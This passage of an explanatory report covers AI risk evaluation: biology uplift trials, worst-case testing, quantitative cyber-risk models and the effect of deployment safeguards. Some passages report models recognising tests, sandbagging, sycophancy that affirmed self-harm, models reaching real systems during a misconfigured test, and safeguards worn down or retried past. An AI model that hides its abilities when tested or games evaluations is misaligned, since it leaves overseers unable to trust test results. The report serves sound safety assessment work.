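The chat logs help explain the small benefit. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

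A study done entirely on computers had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology questions and coding tasks, some with AI and some without. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

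| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | o3 and human experts | o3 beat 94% of the experts |
| Biology tasks on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | Novices with and without AI | About 17% and 5% correct |
| Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | Novices with and without AI | 5.2% and 6.6% finished the core tasks |

All three rows involve models from roughly the same period, so better models can't explain the differences. The participants and study designs also varied, but the most likely explanation is that the kind of work differed. Laboratory work requires manual skill and trained observation as well as correct answers. The third row indicates that novices still couldn't do a virologist's work in 2025, though a developer with only the first row might have concluded that they could.

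### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The results also don't show that the models made no difference. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting novices' success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the core tasks, and two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

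Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The trial is better evidence against very large effects, since a tenfold increase would fit the data badly.

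Some researchers would stop testing for statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, argues that such studies should describe how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't yet need a single yes or no. Hong and colleagues' logs partly support this, since the record of steps and wrong answers is more informative than the nine successes. But without a comparison group, assessors can't tell how much of the progress was due to AI, which they need to know to estimate marginal risk. Counting the steps people reach in both groups gives assessors some descriptive detail and some evidence of AI's effect.

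The result also depends on the tools the AI group had, which changed even during the trial when GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the end. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating any single study as evidence about one configuration of model, users and task. By the middle of 2026, Rabanser and colleagues were testing GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and stronger models have followed. Better models and more practice could remove several of the obstacles in the trial, such as wrong DNA sequences and clumsy questions from users. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

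The trial therefore provides no evidence about whether the models of late 2026 are safe or dangerous in a novice's hands. Someone would have to run it again to find out. A new result could matter a great deal. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

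### Why the worst result is a lower bound

A model's worst behaviour is at least as bad as the worst that testers find, and may be far worse. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to reveal that a version of GPT-4o was excessively sycophantic (it flattered and agreed with people too much). After its release, the model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Casper and Mindermann cite this as an example of tests underestimating the worst case.

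Simple statistics explain part of the problem. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 failures daily. Even this limit holds only if the test conversations are a fair sample of real ones. They won't be if users are lonelier than the testers, or if attackers are searching for failures.

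Testers may also get less out of a model than later users will. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests often allow fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than people will have after release. To make up for this, some testers remove the model's training to refuse requests, give it better tools, or slightly alter its weights. These methods uncover more bad behaviour and so raise the lower bound, but they can't establish an upper bound. According to Casper and Mindermann, no established method can give high confidence about a model's worst case.

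Test results are also less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. When the testing organisation Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model frequently stated that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned (whether it would behave as its developers intend). Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. In experiments, some models have also done worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

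How much this weakens a good result depends on how often a badly behaved model would notice the test. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful tendency. A harmless model always passes their test. A harmful one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does. After a pass, the chance that the model is harmful is:

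P(harmful | pass) = 0.1*q* ÷ (0.1*q* + 0.9)

Here *q* is the chance that a harmful model passes the test. If a harmful model never recognises the test, *q* is 0.2, and a pass lowers the testers' estimate of the chance that the model is harmful from 10% to about 2%. If it recognises half of all tests, *q* is 0.6 and the estimate falls only to about 6%. If it recognises every test, the estimate stays at 10%.

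A failed test is still good evidence of a problem, since a model trying to look harmless has no reason to fail. Propensity tests are affected most when a model recognizes that it is being tested, because they depend on the model behaving as it normally would. Tests of ability are less reliable only if the model holds back. Testers can remove clues that reveal a test, such as unnaturally neat scenarios, and watch for signs that the model has recognized it, but they can't be sure they have found every clue.

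### Choosing a suitable test

Regulators have to decide which of these many imperfect methods to require. Under the European Union's legal principle of proportionality, a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply this principle to tests of AI models. They propose that a suitable test should be realistic (close to real conditions), sensitive (able to detect meaningful differences in performance), specific to the risk in question, and rigorous as a measurement. A suitable test is necessary if no cheaper or less intrusive test is as informative, and balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh what people learn from it.

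One of their examples is HonestCyberEval, a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit flaws that researchers have planted in software. The same criteria also work for the laboratory trial:

| Criterion | HonestCyberEval | The trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Weak: the model sees which parts of the code contain the planted flaws | Fairly strong: real laboratory work over eight weeks, but with equipment and materials supplied |
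| Sensitive | Limited: a narrower range of tasks than in rival tests | Weak on the main outcome, with nine successes, and better on steps reached |
| Specific | Good for an attacker looking for unknown flaws, but not for other kinds of attack | Good for novices working alone, but not for trained biologists |
| Rigorous | Adequate, though a larger set of tasks would give firmer statistics | Strong on randomisation and blind judging, weak on numbers |

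HonestCyberEval may be the better test to start with, even though it looks worse on most rows. It is cheap to run, and a model that fails it probably lacks the ability, as with the easy question sets behind if-then commitments. Mougan and colleagues therefore suggest starting with such tests and moving to harder ones only when a model passes or the result is unclear. In their example, the next tests are BountyBench, which is closer to how security experts work, and CyberGym, which covers more flaws and appears to cost the most to run.

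This works well for software, where a harder test mostly takes more computing and setup time. In biology, the next step after a set of questions can be a two-month laboratory trial with 153 people. The results of the 2025 trial came out six months after its last session, and few developers will hold back a finished model for that long. Developers will mostly have to rely on quicker tests when deciding whether to release a model, so trials are most useful for finding out how well those tests predict what people can do.

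## Turning test results into estimates of expected harm

A model that solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles might help criminals do much more damage or hardly any more, so assessors need a way to convert the score into an estimate of harm. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on open problems grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, compare two leading proposals. One, from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates harm in dollars a year. The other gives the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold set in advance.

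Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide SaferAI's method into six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios.
2. Build a risk model of each one.
3. Estimate the baseline, without AI.
4. Pick key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how much an AI with a given score would change the baseline.
6. Combine their answers.

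A "risk model" is a set of calculations about a scenario, separate from the AI model whose risk it describes. For deliberate misuse, the calculation multiplies four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues developed the method on cyberattacks and believe it also suits biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. They don't claim this for harms like bias or lost jobs, which don't follow a distinct sequence of events.

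### From a scenario to a baseline

The first step is to sort possible attacks by attacker, target and method. For cyberattacks, this gives 560 combinations, far too many to model. Murray and colleagues keep those that have been common or that AI seems likely to change, and drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded defence network.

An invented example shows how the rest works. Criminal groups break into small companies' computer networks and demand money. Without AI, there are 200 such groups, each group tries 10 companies a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000:

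200 × 10 × 0.05 × $500,000 = $50 million a year

The 5% is hard to judge in one go, so the second step splits it into stages. Suppose that a group has a 50% chance of getting into the network, then a 25% chance of producing malicious software that works there, and then a 40% chance of making the company pay:

0.50 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.05

Each percentage applies only to attempts that got through the previous stage, so the percentages can be multiplied even though a group that is good at one stage is probably good at the others.

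Splitting an attack into stages makes each question easier to answer and shows which stage holds attackers back most. But every stage needs its own estimates, and experts may imagine different methods at different stages, so their combined answers may describe an attack that couldn't happen. Murray and colleagues therefore stop splitting once an expert can estimate a stage, or when good data exist for a whole stage but not for its parts.

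For the third step, the baseline, the researchers use past attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and an expert then reviews the figures. To test whether such a review catches mistakes, they sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but a test with one reviewer and three planted errors can't show how often smaller mistakes get through.

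### From a benchmark score to uplift

In the fourth step, Murray and colleagues choose benchmarks as indicators because they are cheap and work for any AI model. Uplift trials would be more informative, but they cost much more and their results go out of date quickly. The method needs benchmarks on which even the best models score well below the maximum, with tasks that resemble the stages of the attack and can be ranked by difficulty. A poorly chosen benchmark, with the validity problems described in the previous section, affects every later step.

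In the fifth and hardest step, experts look at one benchmark task and imagine an AI that can solve it, and any easier task, at least nine times out of ten, but usually fails at harder ones. They then estimate a factor in the risk model, such as the chance that a criminal group with this AI gets through a particular stage. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.

For every estimate, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, their best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies in the range. This reduces the overconfidence people tend to show when asked directly for, say, a 90% range. The four questions are part of the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method. The experts discuss their first answers to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, then estimate again, but they don't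 have to agree.

Suppose that the experts in the invented example expect an AI model with a certain score to attract more groups, speed up their work, improve their software and help them demand larger sums. There are now 260 groups making 12 attempts each. The second stage succeeds 28% of the time and the third 50%, which raises the overall success rate to 7%, and the damage rises to $550,000:

260 × 12 × 0.07 × $550,000 ≈ $120 million a year

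This is 2.4 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is about $70 million a year. This estimate assumes that every group can use the AI without restriction.

None of the four changes looks dramatic, and it isn't obvious how much of the increase to attribute to each. If only the success rate changed, harm would rise by $20 million. If the success rate changed last, after the other three, it would add $34 million. Logarithms avoid this dependence on order, because they turn multiplication into addition. The success rate rose by a factor of 1.4, so its share is:

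ln 1.4 ÷ ln 2.4 ≈ 0.336 ÷ 0.876 ≈ 38%

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 260 | 1.3 | 30% |
| Attempts per group | 10 | 12 | 1.2 | 21% |
| Probability of success | 5% | 7% | 1.4 | 38% |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 | 1.1 | 11% |

Half of the increase comes from the first two rows, which describe how many attacks take place. A test of whether the AI makes a single attack more likely to succeed would miss that half.

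### Combining uncertain estimates

So far, the example has used a single number for each factor, but experts give ranges. In the sixth step, a computer fits a curve to each expert's answers, with its peak at the best guess. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that stay between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as damage, they use a related curve called PERT, which has a lowest value, a most likely value and a highest value. Its average is:

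mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

An expert might think that a successful attack most likely costs $450,000, with a probability curve from $200,000 to $1 million. The average is then $500,000, the figure in the baseline. It is higher than the most likely value because the curve extends further above that value than below it.

A Bayesian network connects these curves. It is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one box to another means that the first affects the second. Each box contains the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the boxes that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors of the attack. When a new AI model comes out, an assessor enters its scores and gets a new estimate of harm without consulting the experts again.

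A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times with random values. Each time, it picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's curves, and multiplies the values together. The results show the average harm and how likely the harm is to exceed a given amount, such as $200 million a year. The spread of the results reflects the experts' uncertainty about average yearly harm. It leaves out random variation from year to year, so it doesn't show how bad a bad year could be.

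### One benchmark and one probability

The calculation depends on how well experts judge what a benchmark score means for crime. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had examined that judgement in an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked cybersecurity experts to estimate a criminal group's chance of completing one stage of an attack on a large company, creating and installing malicious software. Professional forecasters had put that chance at 25% without AI.

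The benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. It records how long the fastest human team needed for each puzzle, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. The experts considered five of the puzzles, which had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. They estimated that the AI models of the time would raise the group's chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

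That last range is wide mostly because the two groups of experts disagreed. On the fourth puzzle, the three experts in one group whose answers counted gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two in the other both said 33%. The average is about 48%, a figure none of the five gave. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard problems would help them greatly. The second group thought that real attacks involve many connected problems at once, so an AI that solves them one at a time, as in a competition, would help only a little.

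The researchers invited twenty experts, but only seven finished the exercise, and two of those had misunderstood the question, which left just five. The experts also had only 15 minutes per puzzle. A larger group with more time would give a more stable average, but its members might well disagree in the same way. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind won't help, because the experts disagree about what solving them shows. A trial with real people would address that question directly.

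Some researchers skip the intermediate stages and ask people to estimate the likelihood of the final harm. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, that raises expected deaths from 300 to 1,500 a year. This approach takes far fewer questions, but the answers don't show which part of the pathway the specialists thought AI would change. That omission matters here because in 2025 the success of AI models on troubleshooting questions did not translate into a clear benefit for novices in the laboratory.

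### Nine kinds of cyberattack

SaferAI published its first full set of results in December 2025. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models of nine scenarios. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a state stealing secrets, and include ransom attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of infrastructure. The attack stages in the models come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 categories.

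Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransom attacks on smaller companies. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The scenario has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, which makes 50 estimates per expert in each of two rounds, and each estimate needed a range and a reason. To reduce the work, experts could skip any factor that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

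For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the questions in five roles, each with a different background in cybersecurity. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

With the best AI of the time, expected harm was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. With an AI that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks, the estimates were much higher still. AI didn't consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers. Using the same logarithmic method as in the invented example, the researchers found that no single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. In some, the increase came mostly from more attackers, and in others from attacks being more successful or more damaging. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

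In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransom attacks on large companies, AI seemed to reduce the harm. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of 2025 could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the decline is probably an artefact. The baseline curves often stretched far towards high values, and the simulated experts tended to replace them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the invented example, suppose an expert keeps the most likely damage at $450,000 but narrows the curve to between $350,000 and $550,000. The average falls from $500,000 to $450,000, although the expert never said that AI makes attacks less damaging. If the averages of all four factors fell by the same 10%, the total would fall by about a third.

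The largest increase at 2025 levels of ability was in email fraud, which depends on deceiving people. Neither of the study's two benchmarks tests deception, so the estimates for email fraud depend on guessing how persuasive an AI is from how well it solves technical problems. The researchers considered two dozen benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to find them.

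The study defines "current AI" by the best results used in its final simulations in October 2025, which were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Those scores are now more than a year old, and AI models have improved greatly. The study's estimates for an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks were hypothetical in 2025, but they may now be closer to reality than those for "current AI". Once models solve nearly every task, neither benchmark can measure further progress, and the researchers would need new ones by their own criteria.

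### Human and simulated experts

The main argument for simulated experts is that a single risk model can take human experts up to a month of part-time work, and few people know enough about both AI and cybercrime. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) suggest in *Scalable Delphi* that language models may have learned enough from academic papers and threat reports to give useful probabilities. If so, assessors could estimate far more risks and repeat the estimates for every new AI model.

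Human and simulated experts both estimated the scenario with ransom attacks on smaller companies, so their estimates can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were sometimes as much as 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If three quantities are each 60% lower, their product is about a sixteenth as large. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates.

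It isn't clear whether the human or the simulated experts were closer to the truth. One human expert estimated a factor with AI at only a third of its baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same value for a factor at every level of AI ability. The simulated experts' estimates of harm were sometimes lower for a more capable AI than for a less capable one, although the more capable AI could by definition do everything the other could. Murray and colleagues think the simulated estimates may be systematically too low, which would affect most of their results.

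Murray and colleagues also checked the simulated experts for consistency by describing the same AI models first by their Cybench scores and then by their BountyBench scores. The estimates differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points. This consistency doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, however. Jackson and colleagues also note that the method is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. The estimator may share that system's blind spots, and a sufficiently capable model might even give misleading answers on purpose.

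Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which kind of attack to prepare for first. This is reasonable, but some of the comparisons are also doubtful. For example, espionage came out as one of the scenarios where AI helps attackers least, but the shape of the curves distorted that result.

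### A network for setting thresholds

The second leading proposal comes from *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper found that developers' thresholds for cyber risk often depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". These thresholds also treat risk as yes or no, so a model that falls just short of a certain ability counts as safe. The paper recommends a Bayesian network whose final node is the threshold, so the result is the probability that a model has crossed it.

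A tiny invented network for email fraud has two causes. There is a 60% chance that AI-written emails fool most people, and, independently, a 30% chance that email filters fall behind. An expert fills in the last column:

| Emails fool most people | Filters fall behind | Chance of crossing the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 2% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives the overall chance:

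(0.18 × 0.50) + (0.42 × 0.10) + (0.12 × 0.10) + (0.28 × 0.02) ≈ 15%

If a new study shows that the emails do fool most people, the chance rises to 22%. If companies make sure the filters keep up, it falls to about 7%. Investigators can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If fraud has clearly crossed the threshold, the probability that filters have fallen behind rises from 30% to 68%, so investigators have reason to check the filters first.

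Jackson and colleagues use email fraud to illustrate how researchers could assemble a real network. It would need boxes for how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how much of the work is automatic, and how many attacks there are. Some evidence exists for each. In one experiment, people clicked on links in 54% of emails from a fully automated system, the same rate as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary fraudulent emails. An industry group counted about 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, four times as many as five years earlier. But we can't tell from this count how much of the growth is due to AI, and much of it may have other causes.

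Both proposals use Bayesian networks, but they suit different decisions. SaferAI's method estimates the amount of harm, which assessors can compare with the cost of a defence or the benefits of a release. The threshold network is better for deciding when a developer must stop and act, and it includes defences as separate boxes. But in that network, a box with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows, which few experts could fill in sensibly. Its arrows also can't form a loop, so it can't directly show filters improving in response to attacks and attackers then adapting to the filters. Society must decide how much risk is acceptable, because no network can determine that.

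### Correlated factors, static defenders and thin data

The four factors in SaferAI's formula are unlikely to be independent. If AI makes attacks more successful, crime becomes more profitable and more groups take it up. In the invented example, suppose each of the four figures for the scenario with AI could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 2.25, giving a range of $53 million to $270 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, the factor is 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the range is $24 million to $610 million.

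SaferAI's simulation captures some of this because it draws all the values in one run from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything will produce some very high totals. The simulation doesn't capture the link between success and the number of attackers. In *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, an online post about the method, its developers reply that they could model such links, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each. Ten factors form 45 pairs, so modelling these links could add more guesswork than it removes.

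Weak testing or sandbagging can cause a more serious shared error by making a benchmark score too low, which makes every estimate that depends on it too low. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of this error would matter more than any other factor in a complete risk model.

Another simplification is that attackers get new AI while defenders stay as they were. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. In the invented example, better defences might reduce the success rate from 7% to 2.9%, which would bring total harm back to $50 million even with more groups, more attempts and larger losses. The extra $70 million therefore depends partly on the assumption that companies will be slow to respond.

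The baseline data are also poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and companies that sell security products benefit when threats look large. If the invented example had started with 400 groups instead of 200, and AI still increased their number by 30%, the baseline would be $100 million and the added harm $140 million. Total harm would still be 2.4 times the baseline, which is a good reason to trust the ratios more than the dollar amounts. The data may not improve, because once most criminals use AI, nobody will be able to observe what they would have done without it.

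Experts who estimate an average rarely give enough weight to extreme cases, so Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these tail risks separately.

So many inputs are uncertain that even "about $120 million" is too precise. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that detailed risk models are worth building with such poor data, since more detail can make a guess look like a measurement. Many favoured using several simple risk models with different assumptions. These might give different totals but rank the same defence as the most effective at reducing harm, which is enough for many decisions.

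### The case for publishing numbers anyway

Supporters of these methods mostly accept the criticisms, but reply that people who decide whether to release a model already judge its risks, and that giving explicit numbers makes their disagreements visible. In the pilot study, both groups could have said that AI offers criminals "some help", and nobody would have noticed that they disagreed. Because they gave numbers, readers can calculate how much the disagreement matters. The pilot's experts estimated the step that is the second stage in the invented example. Using one group's 33% for that stage gives a total of $142 million a year, and using the other group's 60% gives $257 million. A trial that settled this question would therefore be worth a lot of money.

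*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* compares AI risk assessment with the early days of nuclear safety. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers around it. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was possible but very unlikely, which required probabilities. The first major study, published in 1975, drew intense criticism, and in 1979 the US nuclear regulator withdrew its support for part of the findings. But the study had stated its assumptions, so reviewers could challenge them one at a time, and the methods improved. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because reactors change slowly and engineers had decades to refine their estimates, whereas estimates for an AI model may be out of date within months.

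Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong than a vague claim of "significant uplift". One of SaferAI's risk models predicts that criminal groups will each carry out many more ransom attacks once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice. If AI reaches that level and the companies see no change, the researchers will know which estimates to revise first.

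## From the tested model to the deployed system

The estimate of $70 million a year in extra harm assumed that every criminal group could use the AI without restriction. This is roughly true when a developer publishes a model's weights, but most leading models reach the public through an app or website that the developer controls. Evaluators therefore have to specify which deployment an estimate applies to.

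Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, borrow the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It lists who has access, which safeguards are running, what the developer monitors and what would make the case invalid. The paper's sketch of a safety case allows for one year of improvements in the tools and prompts people use with the model. If improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

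### What changes after the test

Access determines how many people can use the model's abilities. If only half of the criminal groups in the invented example could get the AI, and the others carried on as before, the extra harm would fall from $70 million to $35 million. But developers can be wrong about who has access to what. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its platforms for collecting human feedback, where the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often with screening too weak to keep out even less sophisticated attackers.

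Tools mostly affect the chance of success. Suppose the AI in the invented example can run its malicious software and correct the errors, which raises the chance of success at the second stage of an attack from 28% to 35%. Total harm then rises from $120 million to $150 million a year. Testers can also be mistaken about which tools a model has. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems. The models had internet access because an outside organisation's test environment was misconfigured.

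Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and closing the accounts of people who misuse it. The risk that remains with these in place is called residual risk. Safeguards that work in short tests may weaken in use. People hold long conversations with chatbots, which can wear down safety training, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Some users also have permission to bypass safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for exempting trusted users from the filters, presumably because biologists have good reasons to ask about dangerous organisms.

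Defenders affect the estimate too. If more companies in the invented example keep backups and refuse to pay, and the third stage succeeds 40% of the time instead of 50%, total harm falls from $120 million to $96 million with no change to the AI. The Knight essay makes a similar point about Hurricane Katrina. Weak public services and crumbling infrastructure contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, as did the broken levee, but the recovery effort concentrated on the levee and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system.

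### A rare failure in a common task

For accidents, an estimate also needs to include how often people use the system for the task in question:

harm per month = uses × failure rate × share of failures nobody catches × damage per failure

In an invented example, a news company uses AI to write headlines and to check stories for legal problems.

| Task | Uses a month | Failure rate | Failures | Failures that staff catch | Errors published |
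|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 100,000 | 0.5% | 500 | 90% | 50 |
| Legal checks | 50 | 20% | 10 | 50% | 5 |

The AI fails 40 times as often at legal checks as at writing headlines, but its headlines lead to ten times as many published errors. Legal checks are the larger risk only if a published error from a legal check does more than ten times as much damage as one from a headline.

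*Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) builds this reasoning into a framework based on the United Nations' principles for business and human rights. The framework rates a risk by how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and which groups they belong to, whether someone can put it right, and how likely it is. Likelihood combines the failure rate with how common the task is. The framework doesn't use a model's output to measure whether someone can put a harm right, because that depends on the organisation using the model. For example, a newspaper with careful editors can correct a headline that a website without editors would publish.

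In a test of the framework, five models wrote headlines for news stories about Donald Trump's false claim, in a September 2024 debate, that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating people's pets. Of these headlines, 18.5% failed to correct the claim, with rates ranging from 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. Claude failed least often, but the headlines in which it failed were more likely than GPT-4o's to single out a vulnerable group: 72.8% of them mentioned the immigrants' ethnicity, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4o.

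Much rarer failures could still matter because the task is so common. Only 0.2% of the headlines clearly reversed the political slant of the original, but at 100,000 headlines a month, editors would have 200 reversals to catch. Small differences between models mean little, because these figures come from coverage of a single event and the keyword method for judging whether a headline corrected the claim agreed with human readers only 79% of the time.

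### The choice of baseline

In the invented cyber example, the $70 million is the extra harm from the new AI compared with having no AI. But criminals can already use other models. Suppose that freely available models account for $45 million of the extra harm, which leaves $25 million that only the new model adds. The developer's safeguards stop 60% of that, which leaves $10 million. The safeguards can't reduce the $45 million, because groups that the developer turns away can still use the other models.

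Suppose also that the developer's previous model, which the new one replaces, added $6 million. Total harm per year is then as follows.

| What criminals can use | Total harm a year |
|---|---|
| No AI | $50 million |
| Freely available models | $95 million |
| Those and the developer's previous model | $101 million |
| Those and the new model, with safeguards | $105 million |
| Those and the new model, without safeguards | $120 million |

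With the release's safeguards working, harm is $55 million higher than it would be without AI, $10 million higher than it would be with only the free models, and $4 million higher than it was the day before the release. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures. The $55 million figure is most useful to a government that wants to know how much AI adds to crime, and the $4 million figure to a developer deciding whether to replace its old model.

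Different assessors use different baselines. Murray and colleagues start from a world without AI, but note that this works differently for loss of control over AI systems, which has no earlier version to compare with. Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds on biological and chemical weapons. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) recommend that organisations compare an AI system with the existing process it would replace. This is useful when nobody knows the true error rate of either, as often happens when outcomes take years to appear.

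*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, whatever the baseline, because the same percentage can mean very different numbers of deaths. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks matters far more than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

### If the safeguards fail or the weights are public

The 60% in the invented example refers to harm, which is different from the share of requests that a filter blocks. If a filter blocks 60% of dangerous requests, and a group can try five times with independent results, its chance of getting through at least once is:

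1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

The filter would then stop only about 8% of the groups, and the release would add $23 million a year instead of $10 million. The filter would have to block about 90% of requests to stop 60% of groups that try five times. Closing accounts after the first attempt would also help, because it limits the number of tries.

If someone finds a method that reliably defeats the safeguards and shares it, the release adds the full $25 million a year. The developer can limit the damage by fixing the problem. If that takes three months, the added harm for the year is about $14 million:

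(¼ × $25 million) + (¾ × $10 million) ≈ $14 million

A developer that publishes the weights can't do this. Anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and train the model to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. Over four years, the release would add $100 million, compared with $40 million for a model whose safeguards hold. It could add more if criminals train the model further for their own purposes, or less if companies improve their defences.

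Publishing the weights also changes the baseline against which other developers measure marginal risk. Freely available models now account for $120 million in total harm, so a rival could release an equally capable model without safeguards and calculate a marginal risk of zero.

### Many small additions

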